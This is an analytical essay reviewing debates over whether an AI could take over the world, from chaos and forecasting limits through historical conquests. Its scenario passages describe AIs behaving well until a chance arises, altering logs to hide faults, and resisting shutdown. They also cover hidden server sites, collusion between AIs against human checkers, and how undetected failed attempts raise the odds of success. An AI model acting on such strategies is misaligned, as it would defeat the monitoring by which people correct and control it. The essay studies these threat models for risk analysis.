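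This defense explains how an AI could succeed in biology without perfect prediction, but breeding and editing both depend on trial and error, so it supports Lee on the question of experiments. The figure of a week then becomes very hard to defend, because cells would grow no faster even if a superintelligence got through MIRI's two hundred years of thinking in that time. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and could go through about 500 generations in a week, but human cells in a laboratory divide roughly once a day, and trees take years to grow. An AI could master biology in a week only if existing data contained nearly everything it needed to know.

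## How far ahead anyone can plan

A takeover would depend on what people do as well as on proteins and machines. An AI could know exactly how its inventions would behave and still fail because a minister resigned or a general ignored an order. Barak and Edelman argue that nobody can foresee such events far in advance, and that a superintelligence would hardly do better than people.

### Short-term and long-term goals

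Barak and Edelman sort goals by how far ahead they require planning. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge and picking stocks for next week are short-term goals, because people can soon judge the result on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Long-term goals include maximizing a company's value over a decade or a country's output over a generation. Nobody can be confident that a strategy for such a goal is good until they have carried it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, and it might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

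Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they think a takeover also requires that only AIs with long-term goals be powerful in several key fields, and they doubt this will be the case. If it isn't, people will have AIs with short-term goals that are just as good at engineering, hacking and science, and an AI with long-term goals will have to compete with people who use them.

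Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two hypothetical firms. In the first, a human chief executive gets simulations and suggestions from an AI adviser, which has to explain how each proposal would improve something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, the AI is the chief executive and follows a strategy that has no short explanation. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The second firm would have to trust such a strategy for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games.

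An adviser could in effect become the chief executive, because a human executive who finds that the adviser is nearly always right may stop asking for reasons. Something like this happened in chess. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They presume that the human would now contribute nothing. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, dates the change to around 2013. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore depends on the world being unlike chess, and their main reason for thinking it is unlike chess is that the world is chaotic.

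### Why better measurements buy little time

In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to completely different results. The weather is the standard example. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An error that starts at size E grows to E × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size L, it lasts for

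t = 2 × log₂(L/E) days.

If meteorologists measured today's weather 1,000 times more accurately, the error would have to double about ten more times to reach L, so the forecast would last about 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | about 7 |
| 1,000 times | about 20 |
| 1 million times | about 40 |
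| 1 billion times | about 60 |

Forecasting an extra year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. A cleverer forecaster can make better use of the measurements but cannot make up for the precision they lack.

Barak and Edelman think human affairs are similar. Errors grow the further ahead someone tries to predict, until they level off at those of a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, a genius does no better than an amateur using the same rule. Skill helps most with questions that are neither easy nor hopeless. Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher they cite, tells forecasters to concentrate on this "Goldilocks zone."

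The argument doesn't establish where the zone ends. Barak and Edelman say they mean only that small differences can have large effects, not that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system. Nobody knows how quickly errors double in politics. A ten-year scheme is hopeless if useful foresight runs out after three months, but the argument rules out very little if foresight lasts ten years.

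Some things remain predictable even in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the weather in Stockholm on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. Most of the people who will vote in Sweden in 15 years are already alive, and a planner can count them, even though nobody knows who will be finance minister then. An AI could base a plan on such facts. Its opponents would face the same limit on prediction and find it just as hard to foresee what the AI would do next year.

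Barak and Edelman add that long-range planning would be hard to teach. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts reach a reward 100 steps away, but only about one in 23,000 reaches one 1,000 steps away. The game-playing system AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try again, which nobody can do in real life. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since made it a standard part of training language models, so this obstacle was smaller than it looked. But developers have relied heavily on tasks such as programming, where, unlike in politics, a computer can check the answer and the system can start again.

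### Swedish executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from the job market. Swedish men once took a test of cognitive ability when they entered the army, and economists compared the scores of men who later held different jobs. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average. A score of +0.85 is higher than about 80 percent of men's scores, and +1.2 is higher than about 88 percent.

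| Job | Average score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

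Chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, firms would choose executives from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that firms paying so much are making a mistake and would do better with cleverer executives.

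The figures show that firms want more from a leader than a high test score. They are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence helps with long-range planning. Medical schools select students by grades, which correlate closely with scores on this kind of test, whereas boards also look for experience, ambition and a talent for handling people. Someone who is good at all of those will rarely also have one of the best test scores in the country. High pay may also reflect how much money an executive controls rather than how far ahead the executive can plan.

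The chief executives' scores suggest the opposite, since they rise with the size of the firm, from +0.4 to +0.85, although a large firm involves more people and probably longer plans. All these men are also within the ordinary human range, and comparing people who differ by a third of a standard deviation can't show what a mind far outside that range could do.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, which distinguishes capability from power. They point out that modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of their knowledge and tools. They see a loss of control as happening in two steps, in which AI's capabilities grow and then give it power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence assume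 that power will follow and try to give the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs for its task.

Critics have objected to their dismissal of the word "intelligence." The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) compares intelligence to size. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. This is a good defense of the word, but it doesn't establish how much power intelligence brings. *AI is Not Normal Technology* addresses that question more directly. It argues that people needed intelligence to invent their tools, and that powerful people who aren't brilliant hire physicists who are. An AI could hire people too. The example also shows that the employer usually keeps control, as Lee concluded from the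 careers of Fermi, Szilard and Turing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that this is close to true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. We can therefore learn little from the claim about an AI that has stopped helping them.

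Their predictions are easier to test. They write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest." They believe that both tasks have a high "irreducible error," meaning error from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. They concede that the predictions need to be more precise. For example, it isn't clear how much allowance to make for people who are habitually overconfident or who run out of patience in an argument.

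In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their prediction about forecasting in a guide to AI as Normal Technology. The irreducible error can shrink over time, they say, because better polling makes elections easier to predict, and AI may help people learn to forecast better. But they argue that forecasting differs from chess, where an enormous amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the available data. The prediction is testable as long as "simple" keeps its ordinary meaning, since a human team allowed to consult the best AI forecaster could hardly lose to it.

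The condition about self-interest narrows the persuasion prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor added it because people had little at stake in earlier tests. Some measured only whether people believed a claim, and in another, researchers asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity. Barak and Edelman are also skeptical, remarking that intelligence is little help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But an AI seeking help could often offer people something they wanted. In Karnofsky's scenario, businesses give AI systems work and access because it is profitable, which could happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor were completely right about persuasion.

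### How much room forecasting has

Human forecasters may have stopped improving because of limits in their data or methods, rather than because the remaining error is random. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates error due to chance from error due to ignorance, and argues that better data and methods can remove some of the error that researchers call irreducible. For example, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human researchers had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy in predicting protein structures before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Their methods had caused the plateau, but nobody could have known that from the plateau alone.

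Daniel Reeves helped run a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent for sports results and 6 percent for movie takings. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Reeves argues that most things people want to predict are similarly chaotic, and he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports are a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent.

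Even so, Alexander's estimates of the gains are modest. He takes an event that later happens, and to which a good prediction market gave a 50 percent chance, and asks what chance the best possible AI would have given it. His answer is 54 percent on average if the AI outperformed the best humans by as much as prediction markets outperform simple models, and 62 percent if its lead were as large as that of chess programs over grandmasters. He stresses that these are rough guesses.

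Such a small advantage in foresight is much more useful to an AI that can act, see the result and act again than to one that must carry out a long plan in a single attempt. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate and it is equally confident about every question. An average of 54 percent then means that it picks the right side about 64 percent of the time. A plan that needs ten such guesses to all be right has about a 1 percent chance of working. But if the AI makes 100 independent bets at even odds, it has a better than 99 percent chance of coming out ahead.

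### Steering instead of predicting

An AI that acted in small steps wouldn't need to predict far ahead. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), AI is unlikely to break hard limits such as the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and more likely to find a way around the assumptions that make those limits matter. One such assumption is that reaching a distant goal requires predicting the whole route.

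The earlier example shows why it doesn't. Suppose errors still double every two days, but somebody checks once a day and corrects whatever error they can measure. The remaining error grows by a factor of about 1.4 between checks, and each correction brings it back down, so it never exceeds that level whether the process runs for a week or ten years. Without corrections, it would be 1,000 times larger after 20 days. Similarly, a cyclist can easily ride across town by correcting the steering along the way, though nobody could calculate where a riderless bicycle would end up.

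Chess programs also win this way. They look some moves ahead, choose a promising position, and calculate again after the opponent replies, rarely calculating to the end of the game. Chaos can even help someone who steers, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA sent an old satellite to a comet by using the little fuel the satellite had left and several close passes by the Moon.

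Steering answers the chaos argument, but it works only if the AI can see the results of its actions quickly, knows which way to push and has enough influence to make a difference. Nobody can predict a parliament's behavior as well as NASA could predict a spacecraft's path from the laws of gravity. Each correction is also an action that people might notice, so steering requires the trial and error that skeptics expect to expose an AI. Some actions, such as an open attack, can't be undone if they go wrong.

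Gathering resources is another way to manage without much foresight. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI could collect them now and decide later how to use them. The comparison with the weather is weak here because weather varies within fixed bounds and soon loses all trace of how it started, whereas wealth and technology can build up for generations. A firm that doubles its money this year will probably have more options in ten years, even if nobody can say what the world will look like by then.

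A defender of the chaos argument can answer that "get richer" is a simple rule that anyone can follow, so it gives AI no special advantage. But some people follow it far more successfully than others. To gain an advantage, an AI would need to be better at the short-term work of earning money, writing software and winning customers, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at such work. Their case then depends mainly on people having equally good AI tools of their own, and only a little on the limits of prediction.

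### Goals that nobody intended

Another objection concerns Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term goals. They expect developers to train powerful AI mainly on short tasks, and see no reason for this to produce long-term goals. They point out that a language model could make its later words very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever. It doesn't, because training rewards it for each word separately and never for doing worse on one word to do better on later ones.

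Training could still lengthen an AI's planning horizon by accident. Suppose a company judges a programming AI by what happens in the first hour after its code goes live. The AI might learn to alter the logs to hide faults. If the staff discover this weeks later, they will probably train the AI not to do it. The AI may then learn to leave the logs alone, or to alter them only in ways that nobody finds within weeks. Each round of such training favors systems that look further ahead. MIRI's point about an AI that behaves well until it has a real chance also applies here. An AI that had somehow acquired a long-term goal might do well on every short task so that its developers wouldn't retrain it.

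This does not answer the chaos argument, because it concerns what an AI would want, and an AI with plans for the next decade would still be unable to predict events that far ahead. But it does answer the other half of Barak and Edelman's case, in which people defend themselves with AIs that have only short-term goals. If some of those AIs secretly had long-term goals, people would be weaker than they thought. Barak and Edelman argue that a takeover would require every powerful system to develop more or less the same sort of goal. A few trustworthy systems might therefore be enough to prevent it, but people would still have to know which systems those were.

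## Whether a takeover must succeed at the first attempt

An AI that steers toward power in small steps will make mistakes, so it matters how many it can recover from. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people have to get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try" at running it at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a mistake at that level would kill everyone. The skeptics say the AI also gets only one try, because people will delete it if its first serious attempt at a takeover fails.

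Yudkowsky accepts part of this. His usual example of a very large task for an AI is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says nobody gets 1,000 failed tries at that, "because people will notice." He is discussing an AI that works for people, but a rogue AI would have the same problem.

However, the two claims concern different AIs. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning they would succeed in disempowering humanity if they tried. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about AIs whose attempt would succeed, while the skeptics are thinking of AIs that attack before reaching that point. Both sides could be right, in which case the outcome would depend on whether weaker AIs attack first and how people respond.

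Carlsmith also points out that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try too, since the water could be poisoned. The moon landing succeeded on the first try because people had practiced where failure did less harm. An AI could also practice many parts of a takeover, but not all of them. Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez summarizes an interview about AI and nuclear weapons in which her guests argued that nobody can test a first strike on the real target. Near-certainty of success would therefore be extremely hard to reach, even with AI's help. This is a serious obstacle only for plans that involve disarming a nuclear power by force.

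### Attacks that come too early

titotal argues that the first AI to attack will probably be one that should have waited. Every person and every complicated program has flaws, and training mainly removes the flaws that hurt an AI at its own job. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did his chess no harm. An AI could likewise be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at judging its chances against humanity.

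titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, illustrates this with a simulation. A thousand AIs secretly plan a takeover that needs ten years of preparation. Their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Most are nearly right, but the first attack comes from the most overconfident, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs it typically comes after 7.5 years. Each AI has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none of them attacks early is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten.

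In another version, developers release better and better AIs over five years, and the preparation a takeover needs falls from ten years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The AIs did better when titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the earliest AIs need a century of preparation. Even the overconfident early AIs were then still waiting when far better ones arrived.

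These results depend heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes, and copies of one model would probably all make the same estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Ten is still enough for an early attack in titotal's simulation, but the result is much less certain with two or three. An AI could also allow for its own overconfidence by waiting longer, just as experienced bidders bid less because they know that the winner of an auction has often overpaid.

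Waiting has a cost if rivals are on the way. titotal imagines AIs that each want the whole world for a different goal, so that an AI has to defeat humanity and then all the other AIs. If P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of equally strong AIs, its overall chance is P/N. Suppose P starts at p and grows by a factor of a each year, while N starts at one and grows by a factor of b. After t years the overall chance is

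p × (a/b)ᵗ.

If a is larger than b, the AI should wait until P stops growing. If b is larger, its chances shrink every year, so it should attack at once, even if its chances are poor. An AI that improves slowly therefore has the most reason to attack early. An update to its own software may also count as a rival, because the new version could have different goals.

This reasoning applies to AIs with unlimited goals, and titotal doubts that most AIs will be like that. An AI with modest goals would lose much less when a rival appeared. The AI would also be hurrying to get ahead of stronger AIs, which makes its hurry less reassuring. People were fairly safe anyway if those stronger AIs have good goals, but if they don't, there would be little time to use the warning.

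### How hidden failures change the odds

None of these writers gives the following model, which is only an illustration. An AI attempts a takeover again and again, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. When an attempt fails, people detect it with probability d, and detection ends the game. If they miss it, the AI is back where it started. Its chance of eventual success, P, is therefore

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P,

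which gives P = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | People detect every failure | They detect 50% | They detect 10% | They detect 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

An AI whose attempts fail 99 times in 100 has about a 2 percent chance of winning if people detect half of its failures. If they detect one in a hundred, it has about a 50 percent chance, although its plans are no better. An AI needs a nearly perfect plan only if its failures are easy to detect. The dispute over whether the plan must be nearly perfect is therefore largely about how visible failures would be and how much they would set the AI back.

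Several of the model's assumptions may be wrong. For example, it gives every attempt the same chance of detection, but a failed attempt to guess a password is much easier to miss than a failed attack on an army. A takeover might consist of many steps that are hard to detect, which the AI could retry, and one conspicuous step, which it could try only once. If the conspicuous step had a 10 percent chance of working, the whole takeover would have at most a 10 percent chance, however many times the AI could retry the other steps.

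The AI in this model also has unlimited time. If s and d are both 1 percent, the game lasts about 50 attempts on average. An AI that had time for only ten attempts before its developers replaced it would have a 9 percent chance of success instead of 50 percent.

The chance of success probably wouldn't stay constant either. Suppose people detect every failure but never stop the AI, and they learn enough from each failure to halve its chance next time. An AI that started with a 1 percent chance would then have less than a 2 percent chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. If the AI instead learned more than people did and doubled its chance each time, it would have about an 82 percent chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

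### Whether people would act on a warning

The least certain assumption is that the AI gets no more attempts once a failed one is detected. If people acted on only one in ten of the failures they detected, detecting half of all failures would be no better than detecting 5 percent and acting on every one. The AI with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would then eventually succeed about 17 percent of the time.

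titotal expects a strong reaction. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for just as long. In titotal's view, an AI that deliberately killed people would frighten the public at least as much. Each failed attack would therefore make the next one harder.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence would not attack until it could win, so any warning would come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to build better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers have already caught AI systems lying and trying to escape in tests,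 and that people reacted with indifference.

Their main historical example is COVID. Some laboratories make viruses more dangerous to study them, and the pandemic gave governments an obvious occasion to ban the riskiest of this work, whether or not a laboratory leak had caused it, but they mostly did not. Soares recalls in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that he urged people to improve government policy on biological risks as practice for AI, and says they achieved "approximately nothing." Readers answered that governments had prepared for the Y2K computer bug and set up a system to track asteroids, in both cases before any disaster. COVID is also an unusually unclear warning, since scientists still argue about where the virus came from.

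*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) examines which events might lead people to halt the race to superintelligence. Such an event would have to come early enough, be sudden and shocking, and go beyond what people already expected. People would also have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. A pandemic started with AI's help would probably fail the last two conditions, because investigators might never trace it to AI and doctors would want AI's help in fighting it. A cyberattack might increase demand for defensive AI. The article concludes that quite plausibly no warning will produce an adequate response.

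That conclusion is weaker evidence against titotal than it looks, because the article's cases are human misuse and military uses of AI, and it leaves AIs that go rogue for later research. If an AI attacked on its own initiative, people would have much less doubt about what to blame. A smaller response than a worldwide halt might also defeat the next attempt, for example if companies removed the model responsible and closed the route it had used. But such measures would have to keep working as AI improved.

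### Very many AIs of ordinary ability

Much of this argument doesn't apply to Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes, which doesn't depend on a superintelligence or a brilliant plan. He gets his figure of several hundred million copies by assuming that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million.

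People could shut down such a population by attacking the places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would first want a headquarters that people couldn't easily switch off. They might rent one through human allies, or take over a company's servers while pretending to do their normal work. Once the headquarters had dangerous enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. He thinks restricting AI to a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because one escaped AI could rent idle computers and copy itself.

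The AIs in this scenario could make some mistakes, since losing one site or one copy wouldn't necessarily defeat them. Keeping the plan secret would be harder. If each of 300 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, people would receive about 300 tip-offs. Karnofsky expects people to catch some AIs stealing, lying or exploiting security flaws, but he doesn't think this would make the world stop using AI. Most of the AIs would behave well while they waited for a chance to act together. Even if the threat became clear, he thinks the AIs could survive by spreading across several hidden sites. But setting up those sites would take time, so an early tip-off could still ruin the plan. Copies of the same model might all keep quiet, but the plot would then depend on very few distinct models, and developers who discovered one copy's intentions would know about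 the rest.

AIs might not need to agree on a plan. Carlsmith describes a case in which one AI escapes in one country and a second, unaware of the first, escapes in another. People may have regained control before the second escape if it comes six months later, but perhaps not if it comes within a few days. A war or the sight of another AI rebelling could tempt many AIs to act at once. An early, doomed attack might therefore trigger others as well as warn people. titotal also expects the first attack to trigger more, but thinks they would fail because they would be just as unprepared.

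### Rival AIs as a defense

Lee replies in Understanding AI that people would have AIs too. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and rival companies to catch up within a few months. He adds that people could copy the leading AI and give the copies different goals. He compares this to playing chess against a program by following the advice of a copy of that program, which wins about half the time.

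A few months may not be a short time in such a contest. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, two companies are only a month behind the leader, yet the project still considers it plausible that the leader's best AI would resist being shut down. A copy of that AI would also be a poor adviser if it shared the original's hidden goals, so Lee's defense depends on people being able to change an AI's goals reliably. He accepts that developers can't do this predictably.

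Having many AIs might help with that problem. *The polarity problem* compares two worlds in which any given AI has a 10 percent chance of having good goals. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity has a 10 percent chance of being safe. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might join a coalition with others, as small states do. The calculation assumes that each AI turns out well or badly independently of the rest. If companies all use similar training methods, those methods might fail in the same way everywhere, and then many AIs would be little safer than one.

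MIRI goes further and expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another against humanity. If people asked one AI to check another's designs for microscopic machines, the designer could promise the checker half the universe for approving a dangerous design. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent AIs could trust such promises because they could reason about each other's code, which people can't do.

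titotal considers such alliances unstable, and gives an example with two AIs. If both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of ending up in control. If one attacks the other first, its chance is 51 percent and its victim's is 10. If both attack, each has 20 percent. Each AI does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off. But betraying a partner who waits gains only one percentage point in this example. Even a small penalty for betrayal would make it sensible to wait as long as the other AI did too. Less capable AIs would find it harder to verify promises, so they are the ones people could most plausibly play off against each other.

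Carlsmith argues that people may eventually need several powerful AIs to restrain any one of them, and that those AIs could take over together if they coordinated. People might prevent this by denying the AIs private ways to communicate, or by using simpler software with no goals of its own for some of the guarding. He expects both measures to become harder as AIs become more capable.

titotal also suggests that the best systems will be teams of specialized AIs under a manager. The winner of a triathlon would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The manager needn't be especially clever, so people could replace a disloyal one and lose little. Against this, the skills a takeover needs, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and running large organizations, are also the skills a company would want in one AI that managed its business. A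 rogue manager could use specialized tools too, just as people who are bad at chess can use chess programs.

### Power handed over step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI attempting a takeover. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. People's loss of influence in one area could then spread to others. For example, companies run by AI could spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them.

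No single attempt has to succeed in this account, so the skeptics' arguments about planning and detection hardly apply to it. A different objection is that people would have years to notice and would hold most of the power at the beginning. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to give each system only the access it needs could slow or stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that noticing isn't enough. A company that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose customers to a competitor that used AI, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals, so companies and governments would have to hold back together.

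How well people could do that is a political question, and the limits on what an AI can calculate don't help to answer it. Not every transfer of work to AI would be a takeover. A government that can still replace its AI systems with human officials has only delegated its work. But if it couldn't collect taxes or pay its soldiers without those systems, it might be unable to take back control even if its citizens voted for it.

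## Conquests, coups and extinct species as evidence

No AI has tried to take over the world, so both sides look to history for comparisons. AI risk researchers cite small armies that conquered empires and animals that humans wiped out. Skeptics cite brilliant people who never gained power.

### Three small armies

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued that a small force can win control of a large society without much technological advantage or prior knowledge of the place. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. He says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

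Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then rebelled, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They found more allies, came back in May 1521 and captured the city in August.

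Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. The Spaniards later ruled through other puppet emperors, but they did not defeat the last resistance until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He captured Goa in 1510, lost it a few months later and had to take it again. He failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513.

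These campaigns are good evidence against the claim that a conqueror needs a nearly perfect plan. Cortés and Albuquerque both recovered from defeats that could have ended their campaigns. They improvised as they learned who hated whom, which doesn't require long-range prediction.

### Allies, disease and practice

The small conquering armies had many local allies. For the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The largest group of allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. Historians such as Matthew Restall, who wrote *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, give these allies much of the credit for the victory. Kokotajlo also considers them crucial. He suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

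Disease helped too. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay, citing books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, argued that it was the main reason for the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. The reader added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the change after reading three long history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeats that his reading did not change his overall opinion. Albuquerque's career supports him, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in it.

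For the dispute about AI, the most important correction to the conquest analogy is that the conquerors had prior experience. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands since the 1490s, and Cortés had served in the invasion of Cuba under Diego Velázquez. According to Winter's *Conquest*, the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who accompanied Velázquez, later described the massacres there alongside those in Mexico and Peru. Two expeditions had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and the first lost about half its men. Pizarro had made two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast, on which he seized local people to train as interpreters. The Portuguese had been capturing African ports for about a century.

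The conquerors therefore had plenty of practice at parts of the campaign, though they had never rehearsed the whole. Kokotajlo accepts this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and guesses that the Spaniards were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. No AI would have such experience, so he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. The conquests aren't evidence for this, though it may be true, because nobody thinks the Spaniards won by being more intelligent. A reply in a discussion on Understanding AI makes the same point and adds that Europeans who landed without modern tools would have needed decades to make guns.

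Even the Spaniards' advantage in cunning is uncertain. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner notes that Spanish letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war. Cortés was writing to a king whose pardon he needed, so he had good reason to make lucky escapes look like clever plans.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. Three conquerors from one small region beat three separate powers within a few decades, and he says there were few failures to set against these victories. But several other expeditions failed, so small European forces did not win reliably, even though some of their victories were astonishing. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Juan Ponce de León died after an attack on his Florida colony in 1521. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese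 in 1521 and 1522.

### Animals that humans wiped out

Risk proponents use extinct species to illustrate what a superintelligence might do to people, because the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals is much wider than any gap between two human armies. North America lost about 70 percent of its large-mammal genera, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, around the end of the last ice age, when people were spreading across the continent. Australia had lost most of its largest animals tens of thousands of years earlier, after people arrived there. Scientists still debate how much hunting and climate each contributed to these losses. The role of hunting is clearer for Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known ones by 1768.

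Hunters did not need a plan to drive large mammals extinct. These animals breed slowly, so a population can eventually die out even if deaths only slightly exceed births. If a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1 percent a year, only about ten animals are left after 690 years, and no hunter along the way would have noticed much change. Such an extinction is more like people gradually losing influence to AI than like an AI attack.

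The extinctions are poor evidence about whether an AI could take over without experiments, because humans had improved their weapons and hunting methods by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of years. They could fail many times because a mammoth that survived a hunt couldn't explain spears to other mammoths or organize a defense, as people could against an AI. Africa lost a much smaller share of its large mammals, and a common explanation is that they had evolved alongside human hunters and adapted to them. People might likewise adapt to AI that improves gradually, though they would have far less time.

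The comparison also depends on the assumption, which skeptics dispute, that an AI would be as far above people in intelligence and power as people are above mammoths.

### Scientists and rulers

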